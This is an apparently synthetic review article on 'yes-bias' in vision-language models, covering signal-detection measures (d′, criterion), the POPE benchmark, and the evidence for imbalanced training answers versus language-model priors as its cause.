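# Imbalanced training data as a cause of yes-bias in multimodal models: the evidence and what remains untested

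## What yes-bias is and how it is measured

Yes-bias is a model's tendency to answer "yes" more often than the correct answers warrant. Researchers have studied it mostly in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For example, a model shown a photograph of a kitchen with a table but no couch may well answer "yes" to "Is there a couch in the image?", though it will nearly always be right about the table. Yes-bias differs from general inaccuracy because most of the errors are wrong "yes" answers.

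Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, took a photograph of a woman and a girl at a laptop, covered the laptop with a black patch, and asked three models whether there was a laptop in the image. All three answered "yes".

Yes-bias is usually attributed to training data that contain many more questions with the answer "yes" than with the answer "no". Two rival explanations are that it comes from the language model inside the system, or from the way the system weighs its inputs. Choosing between these explanations requires measurements that distinguish a tendency to answer "yes" from errors in visual perception, and many published scores cannot do that.

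### How the models work

A vision-language model consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. The connector, in the simplest case a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its answer to a yes/no question depends on whether "yes" or "no" gets the higher probability.

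Developers train these systems in stages, which *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes for the first generation. They first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then join the two using captioned images, until the language model can caption a picture sensibly. The last stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. A training item is a positive example if its question or statement fits the image, so that the answer is "yes", and a negative example if it does not.

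### The measures

A yes/no test that asks whether an object is present produces four counts. A "yes" is a hit if the object is there and a false alarm if it is not, while a "no" is a miss if the object is there and a correct rejection if it is not. Recall is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes" that the model answers correctly, and specificity is the same share for questions whose right answer is "no". A yes-biased model has high recall and low specificity.

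The yes-rate is the share of all answers that are "yes". It has to be compared with the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", because that share varies between test sets. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses the difference between the two as its most direct measure of yes-bias. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed that some models prefer "yes", so they made "no" the correct answer to about 40% of the yes/no questions in *Q-BENCH+*. On that set, a perfect model would have a yes-rate of about 60%, and a model that always answered "yes" would be about 60% accurate.

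Paired accuracy is stricter than accuracy on single questions. Each pair has two prompts that differ slightly, in the image or in the question, so that the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on single questions but 0% on pairs.

None of these numbers fully separates a leaning from an inability to tell the cases apart. For that, several recent papers borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard picture. Each question produces some amount of evidence for "yes", and the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Questions about present objects produce more evidence on average than questions about absent ones, but the two spreads overlap. Write H for the hit rate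 (recall) and F for the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, discriminability or d′, is the distance between the two spreads, in units of their width. The second, the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative criterion means that the model needs little evidence before it says "yes". If skewed training answers cause yes-bias, the criterion is where one would expect the effect to show.

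The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot confirm from a single pair of rates. If a rate is 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to the rates first.

The criterion is measured relative to a midpoint that depends on the questions. If a test replaces easy absent objects with ones that look almost present, and the model's threshold stays the same, false alarms rise, recall does not change, and the criterion becomes more negative. A low criterion is therefore weaker evidence of yes-bias on hard questions than on easy ones.

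### POPE, and why accuracy and F1 mislead

The most widely used test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They took 500 images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. Each image had more than three marked objects. For each image, they wrote six questions on the template "Is there a … in the image?", three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not, for a total of 3,000 questions.

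POPE has three splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split draws them at random. The popular split uses the objects that are most frequent in the collection but missing from the picture. The adversarial split uses the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the picture, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a mouse and a laptop.

The 2023 results on the adversarial split included one for LLaVA, an early open model built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. It scored 50.8% accuracy and an F1 of 67.0%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and the POPE paper used it as the main score. An F1 of 67% sounds like a mediocre model that sees something. But a program that printed "yes" 3,000 times without opening the image would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and so an F1 of

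2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

with an accuracy of 0.50. LLaVA's yes-rate was 99.1%. Working back from the percentages, it missed 2 of the 1,500 present objects and correctly rejected 25 of the 1,500 absent ones, which puts its criterion at about −2.6.

F1 is a poor measure here because it ignores correct "no" answers. On a balanced test, a program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, one that flips a coin gets 0.50, and one that always answers "no" gets zero, though all three have the same accuracy and none of them uses the image. Unbalanced tests make the problem worse. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that judges building damage, points out that when a test contains many dangerous buildings, answering "dangerous" more readily can raise recall, accuracy and F1 together, even when the model's ability to tell dangerous buildings from others stays the same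 or declines.

A model that says "yes" to nearly every question will have an F1 near 66.7% however the questions are worded. This weakens one argument in POPE's favour. The 2023 paper reports that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, which it cites as a sign that the test is stable.

The criterion can fall without a model becoming readier to say "yes" on the same evidence, and this may have happened with InstructBLIP, the best model in the same study. Its recall was 93.9% on the random and popular splits and 93.3% on the adversarial split. Its specificity, calculated from the published accuracies, fell from about 84% on the random split to 69% on the popular and 55% on the adversarial. From the random split to the adversarial, its yes-rate rose from 55% to 69% and its criterion fell from about −0.3 to −0.7. Absent objects that usually accompany the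 visible ones may have produced more evidence that they were present.

### A worked example

*CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the raw counts that most papers leave out. CAST is a correction that needs no retraining. Models attend more to a picture when asked to describe it than when asked a specific question, so CAST shifts selected parts of the model towards their state during description while it answers. The counts below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 successor to LLaVA, with and without the correction, and the rates are calculated from those counts.

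| | Popular, original | Popular, CAST | Random, original | Random, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1360 | 1277 | 1340 | 1290 |
| Misses | 140 | 223 | 160 | 210 |
| False alarms | 274 | 120 | 197 | 83 |
| Correct rejections | 1226 | 1380 | 1303 | 1417 |
| Recall | 90.7% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Specificity | 81.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| Yes-rate | 54.5% | 46.6% | 51.2% | 45.8% |
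| d′ | 2.23 | 2.45 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
| Criterion | −0.21 | +0.18 | −0.06 | +0.26 |

In the first column, the hit rate is 1360/1500, or 0.907, which gives a z-score of 1.32. The false-alarm rate is 274/1500, or 0.183, which gives a z-score of −0.91. Discriminability is the difference between the z-scores, 2.23, and the criterion is minus half their sum, −0.21. So the original model distinguishes present from absent objects fairly well and has a mild bias towards "yes".

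With CAST, false alarms fall from 274 to 120, but misses rise from 140 to 223. The paper presents the drop in false alarms as a substantial reduction of yes-bias, but the criterion crosses zero and ends up almost as far on the "no" side as it had been on the "yes" side. On the random split, the original model was close to neutral, and the corrected model is further from neutral.

The formulas can also separate the effects of the two changes. If the criterion had moved to +0.18 while d′ stayed at 2.23, false alarms on the popular split would have dropped to about 147, so most of the improvement the paper emphasises comes from the shifted criterion. Accuracy would have been 86.3%, almost the same as before, so the gain to 88.6% comes from better discrimination. Even a perfectly neutral criterion would have given the original model only 86.7%. At this level of discriminability, a mild yes-bias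 reduces accuracy very little, so if a paper reports only accuracy, the bias could be removed entirely without anyone noticing.

The original model's baseline score on the popular split is 86.2% when calculated from the counts, but 81.9% in the main results of *CAST*. The main results come from sampling answers at random according to their probabilities, and the counts may come from a different setting. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the size of the improvement may depend on the setting.

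### Neighbouring faults

Yes-bias is distinct from inventing objects in captions, though the two faults overlap. The standard measure of invention is CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against those in the picture. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists CHAIR and POPE as separate tests of faithfulness. In the POPE study, MiniGPT-4 said "no" to 1,445 objects and mentioned only 5 of them in its captions. But the two faults can also occur at very different rates, because a model can leave a doubtful object out of a caption but has to answer a yes/no question about it. When asked for a short caption, InstructBLIP invented only 2.6% of the objects it mentioned, but it said "yes" to about 45% of the absent objects on POPE's adversarial split.

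Yes-bias also differs from sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated opinion. The question "Is there a couch in the image?" expresses no opinion for a model to agree with. If a user writes "I don't think there is a couch here, is there?", a sycophantic model drifts towards "no", while a yes-biased one still leans towards "yes".

Yes-bias can also be confused with a failure to process the word "not". Suppose a model is shown a kitchen without a couch and asked, "Is it true that there is not a couch in the image?" The correct answer is "yes". A model that identifies objects perfectly but ignores the "not" will answer "no", while a yes-biased model will answer correctly only because of its bias. If the kitchen does have a couch, both models will wrongly answer "yes", so a negation test that uses only pictures containing the object cannot distinguish them.

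A model's "yes" can reflect its verdict on the proposition, a bias toward the word "yes", or the order in which the prompt lists the options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these effects in text-only models. Across ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or the order. Image benchmarks such as POPE ask each question in only one form, so they cannot separate a bias toward accepting that an object is present from a bias toward the word "yes".

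### How common it is in current models

The near-total yes-bias of 2023 is gone, but milder forms have persisted. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, October 2025) still described overuse of "yes" as a common failure of models like LLaVA. The masked-laptop study measured yes-bias in models from 2023 and 2024, using 500 original photographs and 500 copies with one object blacked out. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" 23 percentage points too often, InternVL2-8B 10 points and Qwen2-VL-72B 15 points. Larger models were not always less biased, as the smallest Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion parameters, leaned slightly towards "no". Part of the excess may be guesswork from context, since a black patch in front of two people at a table hints that something was there.

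The broadest measurement on recent open models comes from *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, November 2026). It tested 18 models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, by asking whether two animal photographs showed the same individual. The correct answer was "yes" for half the pairs. The criterion was negative, indicating a lean toward "yes", for 17 of the 18 models, and it became more negative as the pairs got harder. This shift is not an automatic result of the harder test, which also makes photographs of the same animal look less alike and so should reduce hits as well as add false alarms. However, the task is difficult (average accuracy was 56% on randomly chosen pairs), and "yes" always meant "same", so the test can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to judge two animals identical.

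In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested proprietary models on pairs of short video clips they made with nearly identical backgrounds but different actions or objects. They reported how far each model's yes-rate was from the correct share. GPT-4o said "yes" 11.0 percentage points too often and GPT-5-mini 3.3 points too often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 2.1 points short and Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.8 points short. Human viewers said "yes" 4.4 points too often, so GPT-5-mini is less biased than people on this measure. But it is much less accurate, scoring 29% against 74% for people on a metric that requires consistent answers across matched questions and clips.

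Open models in the same study varied widely. Seven of the eleven leaned towards "yes", with LLaMA-VID the furthest at 50 points and Qwen2.5-VL at 15. The other four leaned towards "no", two of them by about 45 points. Yes-bias is therefore common but not universal among open models, and any explanation of it has to allow for models that lean the other way.

The evidence on the strongest proprietary systems is thin. All four in the video comparison date from 2024 or 2025. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that span several pictures and found 63.1% and 64.4% accuracy, compared with an average of 36.1% across 29 models. These are overall accuracies, so they don't measure whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no".

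## The view that skewed training answers cause it

The most common explanation of yes-bias is that models learn it from the frequency of answers in their training data. A model predicts answers more accurately if it learns how often each one occurs, so if most of the yes/no questions in its training data have the answer "yes", it learns to favor "yes". Strong evidence in an image can override this tendency, but when the image provides little evidence, the model answers "yes".

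On this view, the bias would be reasonable if "yes" were the correct answer as often in use as it was in training. The general problem is called prior shift, or label shift. Classes occur at different rates in training and in use, but the members of each class look the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) illustrates it with a disease outbreak. Each disease still causes the same symptoms, but a patient with a given set of symptoms is now more likely to have the spreading disease, so the diagnosis should change. A yes-biased model would be like a doctor who trained during an outbreak and kept diagnosing the disease just as often after it ended.

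### The log-odds formula

Developers usually train these models with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose that the input tells the model nothing, that a share p of the training answers are "yes", and that the model gives "yes" a probability q. Its average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. So a model trained on eight "yes" answers for every "no" would, without any evidence, give "yes" a probability of 8/9, or 89%. If it then always outputs the more probable answer, it will say "yes" every time.

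When the input does contain evidence, Bayes' rule gives

ln [P(yes | input) / P(no | input)] = ln [P(input | yes) / P(input | no)] + ln(Y:N)

The left side is the log-odds of "yes". The first term on the right is the evidence, or how much more common such an input is among items answered "yes" than among those answered "no". The last term depends only on the training ratio and is the same for every question. At a ratio of 8, the image has to favour "no" by more than 8 to 1 before the model answers "no".

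The formula is standard in research on class imbalance. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) use it to correct image classifiers trained on far more examples of some classes than of others. They subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from the model's score for that class, which removes the last term. They credit earlier work on binary classifiers for the correction, including a 2000 paper by Provost.

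### Predicted yes-rates

To get a yes-rate from the formula, take the two bell curves of signal detection theory, equally wide and a distance d′ apart, and measure the evidence x from the midpoint between them. The logarithm of the ratio of their heights at x is d′x. The model therefore says "yes" whenever d′x + ln(Y:N) is above zero, which puts its criterion at

c = −ln(Y:N) / d′

With a ratio of 8 and a d′ of 2, the criterion is −ln(8)/2, or −1.04. Rayeed and colleagues class a d′ of 2 as strong discrimination, and it gives an unbiased model 84% accuracy. The hit rate is the area under a standard normal curve below 1 + 1.04, which is 97.9%, and the false-alarm rate is the area below −1 + 1.04, which is 51.6%. On a test where half the correct answers are "yes", the yes-rate is the average of these two rates, about 75%.

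| Training ratio (Y:N) | Yes-rate at d′ = 1 | Yes-rate at d′ = 2 | Yes-rate at d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 58% | 53% |
| 8 | 97% | 75% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99% | 84% | 65% |

At a d′ of 2, accuracy on the balanced test falls from 84% when the training ratio of yes to no answers is 1 to 83% at 2, 73% at 8 and 65% at 20. But on a test with the same 8:1 skew as the training data, the biased model would score 92% and an unbiased one only 84%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the bias, which lowers accuracy only when the test has a different mix of answers from the training data.

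The same ratio does more harm when d′ is small, because the criterion is the logarithm of the ratio, divided by d′. A ratio of 2 has little effect on a model with a high d′, but it makes a model with a low d′ answer "yes" almost three times out of four. As d′ approaches zero, any ratio above 1 pushes the yes-rate towards 100%. The masked objects that Li and colleagues asked about are close to this case, because the patch removes most of the evidence.

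A model can therefore answer "yes" almost every time without almost all of its training answers being "yes". LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the questions on the adversarial split of POPE. Its counts on that split imply a d′ of only about 0.9, and by the formula, a ratio of just 9 or 10 "yes" answers to each "no" in training is enough to produce that rate. The estimate is rough because it depends on a recall figure with only two misses.

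### What the formula assumes

The prediction holds only if the model is well calibrated, the test questions resemble the training questions, and nothing else shifts the criterion. All three assumptions are doubtful for vision-language models.

A calibrated model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Menon and colleagues warn that neural networks are often not calibrated, so they multiply the correction by an adjustable factor instead of relying on the class frequencies alone. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network has in effect learned can differ from the frequencies in its data, and that researchers should estimate it from the network's own predictions. If so, a count of training answers would only approximate the last term of the formula.

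*Represented but misread* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how language models use base rates, though the rates were stated in the prompt, not learned in training. Text-only models judged whether a passage was written by an AI, after a prompt that put the share of AI texts at either 20% or 80%. In the 14 comparisons where the models did not give nearly the same answer to everything, the criterion moved reliably all 14 times and d′ only 3 times, as the formula predicts. Going from 20% to 80% should also add 2.77 to the log-odds, but models that had only been pretrained moved by between 0.18 and 1.40. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, changed this underreaction into an overreaction in five of the six model families. If models treat learned frequencies in the same way, which is uncertain, the real effect of a skewed training set could be well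 below or well above the figures in the table.

One result already falls well below the predicted rates. *SVIT* (2023) trained a version of LLaVA at a ratio of 20, and that model said "yes" to 59% of the questions in MME, a balanced test. The formula predicts 84% at a d′ of 2.

The formula ln(Y:N) = −c × d′ gives a way to check the assumption that test questions resemble training questions, because it lets us calculate the implied yes-to-no ratio in training from a model's hit and false-alarm rates. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the counts that Li and colleagues published with the CAST correction imply a ratio of about 1.6 on POPE's popular split and 1.2 on its random split. But the accuracies and yes-rates for the same model in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* imply about 0.6 on MME and about 18 on SugarCrepe, which asks whether a caption fits an image and uses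 false captions that are only slightly wrong.

A single training ratio cannot be both 0.6 and 18, but the model may plausibly learn a separate frequency for each kind of question. Questions that begin "Is there a" and questions that ask whether a caption matches may have had very different answers in training, and the model can tell them apart by their wording. If so, testing the view requires separate counts of "yes" and "no" answers for each type of question, because an overall count cannot confirm or refute it. The gap between the two ratios may also have nothing to do with training frequencies, since nearly true captions lower the measured criterion by themselves.

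POPE has the same problem. The yes-rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B rises from 49.7% on the random split to 52.1% on the popular split and 57.9% on the adversarial split. This looks like the predicted effect of a smaller d′, but the harder absent objects alone could explain the rise, as they could for InstructBLIP, because the model's recall, calculated from the same results, is 90% on all three splits.

Later training can also move the criterion. Wadhawan and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a set of paired images and questions. After further training on preferences between answers, the models said "no" more often than "yes". Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning. But better perception should bring the yes-rate only to the correct share, not below it, so the extra training probably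 shifted the criterion as well. The result supports the idea that training data can set the bias, but it also shows that the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers in one dataset need not be what sets it.

### Who made the claim, and on what evidence

The claim spread in 2023, soon after the POPE paper reported that several models answered "yes" to almost every question. Its most cited source is a 2023 paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, which introduced the training set LRV-Instruction. They wrote that most models were fine-tuned on "unbalanced datasets containing only positive instructions", and pointed to a table comparing their dataset with those used for five other models.

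The table doesn't establish this. It marks all five datasets as lacking hard negatives, but it doesn't count answers, and a dataset without hard negatives can still have many questions with the answer "no". InstructBLIP is one of the five, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA-1.5, notes that InstructBLIP's training mix includes VQA-v2, a large collection of questions about photographs. VQA-v2 has yes/no questions with both answers, so "only positive" cannot be literally true of InstructBLIP. Liu and colleagues gave better evidence elsewhere in the paper that contains the table. They varied the share of negative examples in the training data and found that accuracy on negative examples rose with it. They also offered a rival explanation for hallucination in general, which is that models may rely too heavily on word associations in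 the language model.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *CIEM*, blamed yes-bias on the "distribution bias" of the tuning data. They cited only the paper that introduced LLaVA and gave no count. They also wrote that synthetic instruction data, which a language model writes from descriptions of images, provides only positive samples.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues' own test results fit this explanation only in part. They asked four models about 73,000 yes/no questions, slightly more than half with the answer "yes". LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 leaned strongly towards "yes", with recalls of 95.6% and 94.1% and specificities of 20.8% and 32.5%. BLIP-2 leaned towards "no", with a recall of 65.3% and a specificity of 85.4%. The researchers say that neither BLIP-2 nor MiniGPT-4 was explicitly trained on multimodal instruction data, so a skew in such data cannot easily explain why these two leaned in opposite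 directions. The two models differ in their language models, among other things.

The formula is also hard to apply to MiniGPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, its instruction tuning used only four templates, all designed for captioning. With no yes/no questions about images, that training had no ratio of "yes" to "no" answers, yet the model was heavily biased. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* gives a similar explanation for the original LLaVA, which it says tends to answer "yes" because its training data lacked yes/no questions. This differs from the claim that skewed answers cause the bias, though the two are often treated as the same. If a model has never practised yes/no questions about images, its bias must come from another source, such as the text the language model was trained on or a habit of describing what is in the image.

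Later papers stated the claim more confidently without adding counts. In *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2024) wrote that problems such as an imbalance of positive and negative samples "have been proven to be one of the causes" of hallucination, citing the POPE paper and Liu and colleagues. The POPE paper measured how existing models behaved and did not vary the ratio of positive to negative samples, so only the single ratio experiment by Liu and colleagues could support the word "proven".

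*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), classifies the problem as a lack of data diversity. It says that negative instructions and refusals are rare and that a tendency to answer "yes" may result, then treats that tendency as a sign that diversity matters. This reasoning is close to circular, because it uses the bias as evidence for an explanation of the same bias.

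By 2026 the claim was standard enough that papers could support it with only a citation. In an appendix on yes-bias, Li and colleagues, the developers of CAST, quote the sentence about unbalanced datasets with "predominantly" in place of "only". This makes the sentence more plausible, but they add no figures to support either version. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* is more sceptical, describing the earlier work as "tentative references to imbalanced training data" and citing four papers, including *CIEM* and *Prescribing the Right Remedy*. Its own theory is still compatible with the claim. It proposes that models default to "yes" when they lack detailed information, and it cites some of the same papers to support the existence of that default.

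A sound statistical argument and at least one relevant experiment support the claim, but the chain of citations adds much less support than a reader might expect from its length.

### The case of visual illusions

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, extend the explanation to a different kind of training data. They worked on a competition in which models answer yes/no questions about classic optical illusions. The organisers had altered some of the images so that the illusion no longer held, for example by actually bending lines that normally only look bent. Without extra tools, recent models from Google's Gemini Flash family had nearly perfect accuracy on the unaltered illusions but scored well below chance on the altered ones.

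Their explanation is that almost every illusion on the public internet is genuine, so a model that has seen thousands of them, with captions saying that the lines are really straight, learns that anything resembling the illusion has straight lines. They say that altered versions are nearly absent from public data. They did not count them, though there is little reason to expect many.

Wang and Wang also consider whether the models might have picked up human-like perceptual weaknesses from human writing, but reject this as the main cause. They argue in part that human errors run in both directions, since people can be fooled into seeing a difference that isn't there or missing one that is, depending on the image's design. The models erred in only one direction, which Wang and Wang take as a sign of skewed data.

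The argument works against the rival explanation they chose, but the error would also be one-sided if the language model already had the bias, or if the system gave too little weight to the image. Their own results also include exceptions to the one-sidedness. In colour comparisons in a second task, image compression sometimes changed the colour values slightly, and the model then reported a difference where there was none.

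The skewed-data account explains another of their observations less well. They gave the model tools for drawing on the image, and it could place a perfectly straight reference line next to a curved one, but it then often reported that the curved line was straight. Under the log-odds formula, evidence that strong should outweigh any ordinary training ratio. Either the learned expectation was enormous, or the evidence in the image had little influence on the answer, which would be a fault in how the model weighs its inputs.

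This imbalance also differs from the one in the formula because it concerns which images appear in pretraining, and it can exist even if the word "yes" is uncommon. A model could learn from captions alone that lines in such drawings are straight, and it would then answer "no" if asked whether they were bent.

### Three versions of the claim

Authors who blame "imbalanced data" or "a lack of negatives" can mean at least three things, which call for different remedies.

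The simplest version, which the log-odds formula describes, is that the training data contain too few "no" answers. It predicts a shift in the criterion and no change in d′. It also implies that adding any questions with the answer "no" would help, even ones as easy as whether there is a giraffe in a kitchen.

Another version is that the data contain too few statements that contradict the image. A model trained only on true statements has never had to check one against a picture, so it may not have learned how. This would be a missing ability rather than the leaning that the log-odds formula describes. If so, d′ should be low for absent objects or wrong details, and hard negatives should help more than easy ones. He, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They removed objects from images and found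 that models often still claimed to see them. They concluded that biased training gives models too little guidance about absence, leaving them unable to determine that an object isn't there.

A training instruction can contradict the image without calling for a "no" answer. LRV-Instruction includes negative examples written as requests as well as questions. If a user asks a model to describe the couch in a kitchen that has none, a good answer points out that there is no couch. Such an example teaches the model to check the picture, but its answer doesn't count as a "yes" or a "no".

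The third version is that the data contain too few negated sentences, such as "there is no couch in the kitchen". If few training images are paired with such sentences, a model might treat "a kitchen with no couch" much like "a kitchen with a couch". This would cause errors on negated questions, but it does not directly explain a wrong "yes" to "Is there a couch in the image?"

The same training item can help on one version of the claim and hurt on another. A negated question about a missing couch, to which the right answer is "yes", raises the share of "yes" answers but also gives the model practice with negation and with noticing that something is missing. A dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers would be balanced on the first version but badly lacking on the second if its questions were no harder than whether there is a giraffe in a kitchen.

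## The view that the language model brings it

The second explanation of yes-bias is that the language model already favors "yes" before developers connect it to an image encoder. It may have learned this preference from pretraining on text, or the later training that makes a chatbot helpful may also have made it agreeable. If so, yes-bias could arise even without an imbalance in the image questions, and training on a balanced set of questions would have to undo that preference.

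### Asking about an image that isn't there

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Deng and Zach's *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). They tested three models on an extended POPE, which adds images from A-OKVQA and GQA to the original MSCOCO photographs. Half the correct answers are "yes" throughout. Each cell below gives a model's yes-rate under ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable word, followed by its yes-rate with their correction.

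| Model and images | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MSCOCO | 49.6% → 40.7% | 53.0% → 42.4% | 59.8% → 45.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA | 59.2% → 47.4% | 65.0% → 51.3% | 75.8% → 58.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 60.2% → 48.4% | 71.3% → 55.2% | 76.6% → 58.1% |
| InstructBLIP, MSCOCO | 47.0% → 38.6% | 53.7% → 41.7% | 56.3% → 43.4% |
| InstructBLIP, A-OKVQA | 53.5% → 44.6% | 63.0% → 49.6% | 71.2% → 57.0% |
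| InstructBLIP, GQA | 53.2% → 43.1% | 63.7% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 53.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2, MSCOCO | 59.6% → 41.2% | 65.5% → 42.4% | 69.0% → 44.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2, A-OKVQA | 68.3% → 45.2% | 75.7% → 49.5% | 82.7% → 55.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2, GQA | 61.4% → 40.7% | 70.8% → 46.5% | 74.8% → 47.9% |

As in the earlier POPE results, only the false-alarm rate rises from left to right. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5's calculated false-alarm rate rises from 24% to 47% to 57%, while its recall stays at 96%.

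Liu, Deng and Zach then asked the GQA questions again without the images. They report that the yes-rate was already high, attribute this to "language priors", and conclude that the language model's bias carries over to the vision-language model. They chart the rates but discuss only one count in the text. On the random split, with answers sampled by probability, the model answered "yes" both with and without the image to 1,207 of the 3,000 questions. That count alone shows only that the yes-rate without images was at least 40%.

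Even if the rate was very high, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the model they name for this test is LLaVA-1.5 after its multimodal training, when it had already learned from whatever mix of "yes" and "no" answers its image questions contained. If most of those answers were "yes", the log-odds formula also predicts a high yes-rate here, since removing the image brings d′ close to zero. To separate the two explanations, one would have to ask the same questions of Vicuna, the text model from which LLaVA-1.5 was made.

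A multimodal model tested without an image is a poor substitute for the language model it was tuned from. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and its original language model, Vicuna-1.5-7B, the same multiple-choice questions in text only. Vicuna got 53.9% right and LLaVA got 39.8%. LLaVA's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was also about twice as large, at 0.42 against 0.20. Multiple-choice questions give no yes-rate, so these results don't show whether Vicuna leans towards yes or no.

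### What the correction does

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector, and normally chooses the next word from the last vector alone. Liu, Deng and Zach convert every layer's vector into a score s for each word in the vocabulary, and then calculate that layer's energy:

E = −ln Σ exp(s)

The method takes its answer from the layer with the lowest energy. This measure comes from work on detecting inputs unlike the training data, where low energy marks a familiar input. The method needs no retraining and runs the model only once. In practice it usually picks the second-to-last layer, so it is close to skipping the last one.

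On average, accuracy rose by 4.82 percentage points and the yes-rate moved 8.81 points closer to 50%. But on MSCOCO all nine yes-rates ended up below 50%. LLaVA-1.5 had been almost neutral on the random split, with a criterion of +0.02. The correction raised its criterion to +0.54, and its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 87.5%.

On GQA's adversarial split, where the same model leaned heavily towards "yes", the criterion went from −0.97 to −0.30 and accuracy rose from 69.4% to 79.6%. Discriminability rose only from 1.57 to 1.73, and the change in criterion alone would have raised accuracy to about 77%. So the method seems to push the model towards "no" by a similar amount whether or not it leaned towards "yes", which helps on questions where it had that bias.

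This is some evidence that the language model's last layer contributes to the yes-bias. It isn't evidence of where the bias came from, because LLaVA's multimodal training also changed the language model's weights. Liu, Deng and Zach conclude cautiously that the bias "may originate from the language prior". They support this by citing the LRV-Instruction paper, which is also the usual citation for skewed training answers.

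### Text models often lean the other way

If language models bring the bias with them, they should show it on text. Several studies have found the opposite.

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested four models on seven sets of factual questions. They first sorted the questions by what each model knew. For the yes/no datasets, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They kept a question only if the choice stayed the same when they shuffled the options three times. They then asked each question in two formats, one that required "yes" or "no" and one that offered two options with the same meanings as "yes" and "no".

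Their measure of leaning, Δ, is accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no" minus accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes". A positive Δ means a lean towards "no". Their negative bias score compares the formats:

NBS = ½ (Δ for yes/no − Δ for two options)

On questions where a model lacked the relevant knowledge, this score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives Δ for those questions, in percentage points.

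| Model | Two options | Yes/no | Yes/no, may answer "Unanswerable" | Yes/no, step by step | Yes/no, with a relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −15.4 | +63.8 | +5.3 | +54.1 | +16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +26.4 | +83.0 | −3.4 | +79.3 | +41.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +13.0 | +5.5 | −13.3 | +33.2 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | −15.6 | +27.1 | −0.2 | +41.9 | +15.0 |

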